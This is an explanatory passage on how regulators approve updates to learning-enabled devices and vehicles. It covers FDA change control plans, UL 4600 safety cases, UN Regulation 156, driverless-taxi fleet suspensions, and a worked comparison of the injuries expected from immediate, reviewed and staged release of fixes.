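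US medical-device law has the most developed scheme for approving changes in advance. Since the end of 2022, it has explicitly allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they will collect data, retrain the model and decide whether the result is good enough. Updates can be automatic or manual. Most AI devices on the US market analyse medical images, however, and a test on stored images can reveal most of what a new version will do. A new version of a robot's policy changes which situations the robot gets into, so its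 plan would also need tests in which the robot acts on its own decisions.

### Keeping the safety argument up to date

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard directs developers to consider a long list of hazards and pitfalls, have the argument independently assessed, and keep it accurate for as long as the product is in use. It does not set a fixed list of tests or a pass mark.

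Safety performance indicators are measurements taken during operation that can show a claim in the safety case to be false. The safety case for the braking car might include the claim that the car always keeps enough room to stop. Engineers could test this after every hard stop by recording how much deceleration the road actually allowed and checking whether the gap just before braking would have been long enough. A growing number of failed checks would reveal an overconfident friction estimate before it caused a collision.

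Developers who use UL 4600 have to argue that changes in learned behaviour after deployment do not compromise safety. They choose the method, so they could meet this requirement with a learning-aware analysis, a fixed safety filter or tests of every version. This freedom suits a field whose methods are still changing, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor. UL 4600 is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

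UN vehicle rules let manufacturers update approved vehicles, but some updates need further approval. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, a manufacturer must determine whether it affects any approved system. If it does, the authority may have to extend the approval first. If an update fails during installation, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or reach a safe state. The newer UN regulation on automated driving adds requirements for a safety management system, a safety case, and in-service monitoring and reporting.

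The evidence about updates therefore consists of a record of changes, an assessment of their effects, and data from the road. Neither regulation prescribes a joint analysis of a learning algorithm and the vehicle it controls. The rules on updates are also written for changes that arrive as new software. A car that revises its own estimate of road friction receives no update and keeps the same software version, so these procedures would not record the change.

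### Revising a whole fleet at once

The operator of a driverless taxi service can change how its whole fleet operates at once, by changing the software or restricting where the cars drive. For example, if several cars enter a construction closure on a freeway, the company could suspend freeway rides everywhere but continue to operate on city streets.

The suspension needs little validation because the cars already drive on city streets. A software fix needs much more evidence, since engineers have to repeat the earlier tests and show that the cars now recognise closures.

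For a software fault, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the remedy is often an update that the cars download. The company can announce the recall before it has a fix.

If the company has to suspend freeway rides again a few months later, the two suspensions may have different causes, so the second does not prove that the first fix failed. The cars' behaviour is also not enough to tell whether an update introduced the fault or it was there from the start. To find out, an outsider would need to know which software version each car involved was running, how earlier versions behaved in similar closures, which tests the fix passed, and what conditions the company set for returning to freeways.

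Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published comparisons in which its cars were involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. These comparisons are useful evidence about the service as a whole, but they average over many versions of the software, so they cannot show whether any particular update made the cars safer.

### Known faults and new ones

Developers object that slow approval leaves known faults in service. The FAA partly agrees. Data from service let developers find faults quickly and judge their urgency, but having to assure each update limits how often they can release one. The FAA therefore wants assurance methods for revisions to be proportionate to the change.

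Suppose a fault in a fleet's software causes four injuries a week. Engineers have a fix, but reviewing it would take eight weeks, during which the fault would cause 32 injuries. Releasing the fix immediately would prevent those injuries, but suppose one fix in ten introduces a new fault that causes 50 injuries a week and takes four weeks to find and remove. The expected number of injuries from an immediate release is 0.1 × 50 × 4 = 20, which is fewer than waiting would cause. If the new fault would cause 100 injuries a week, the expected number is 40, and reviewing the fix first is better, provided the review would catch the new fault.

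A staged release can do better than either option. If a tenth of the fleet receives the fix for the first four weeks, the more serious new fault causes 4 expected injuries instead of 40. The old fault causes another 14.4 in the rest of the fleet, for a total of 18.4. This assumes that engineers find the new fault just as quickly in a tenth of the fleet, which is reasonable for a fault that would cause ten injuries a week across the whole fleet but not for one that appears once a year. If the old fault occurs only on freeways, the company can also stop driving on freeways until the fix is ready, though it would lose those rides.

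Engineers often know fairly well how much harm the old fault causes, but they have to guess the other numbers. Regulators have reason to be cautious about those guesses when they come from the company that wants to release the update. Developers could strengthen their case by publishing how many of their past updates introduced a safety fault, how serious each fault was and how long it stayed in service.
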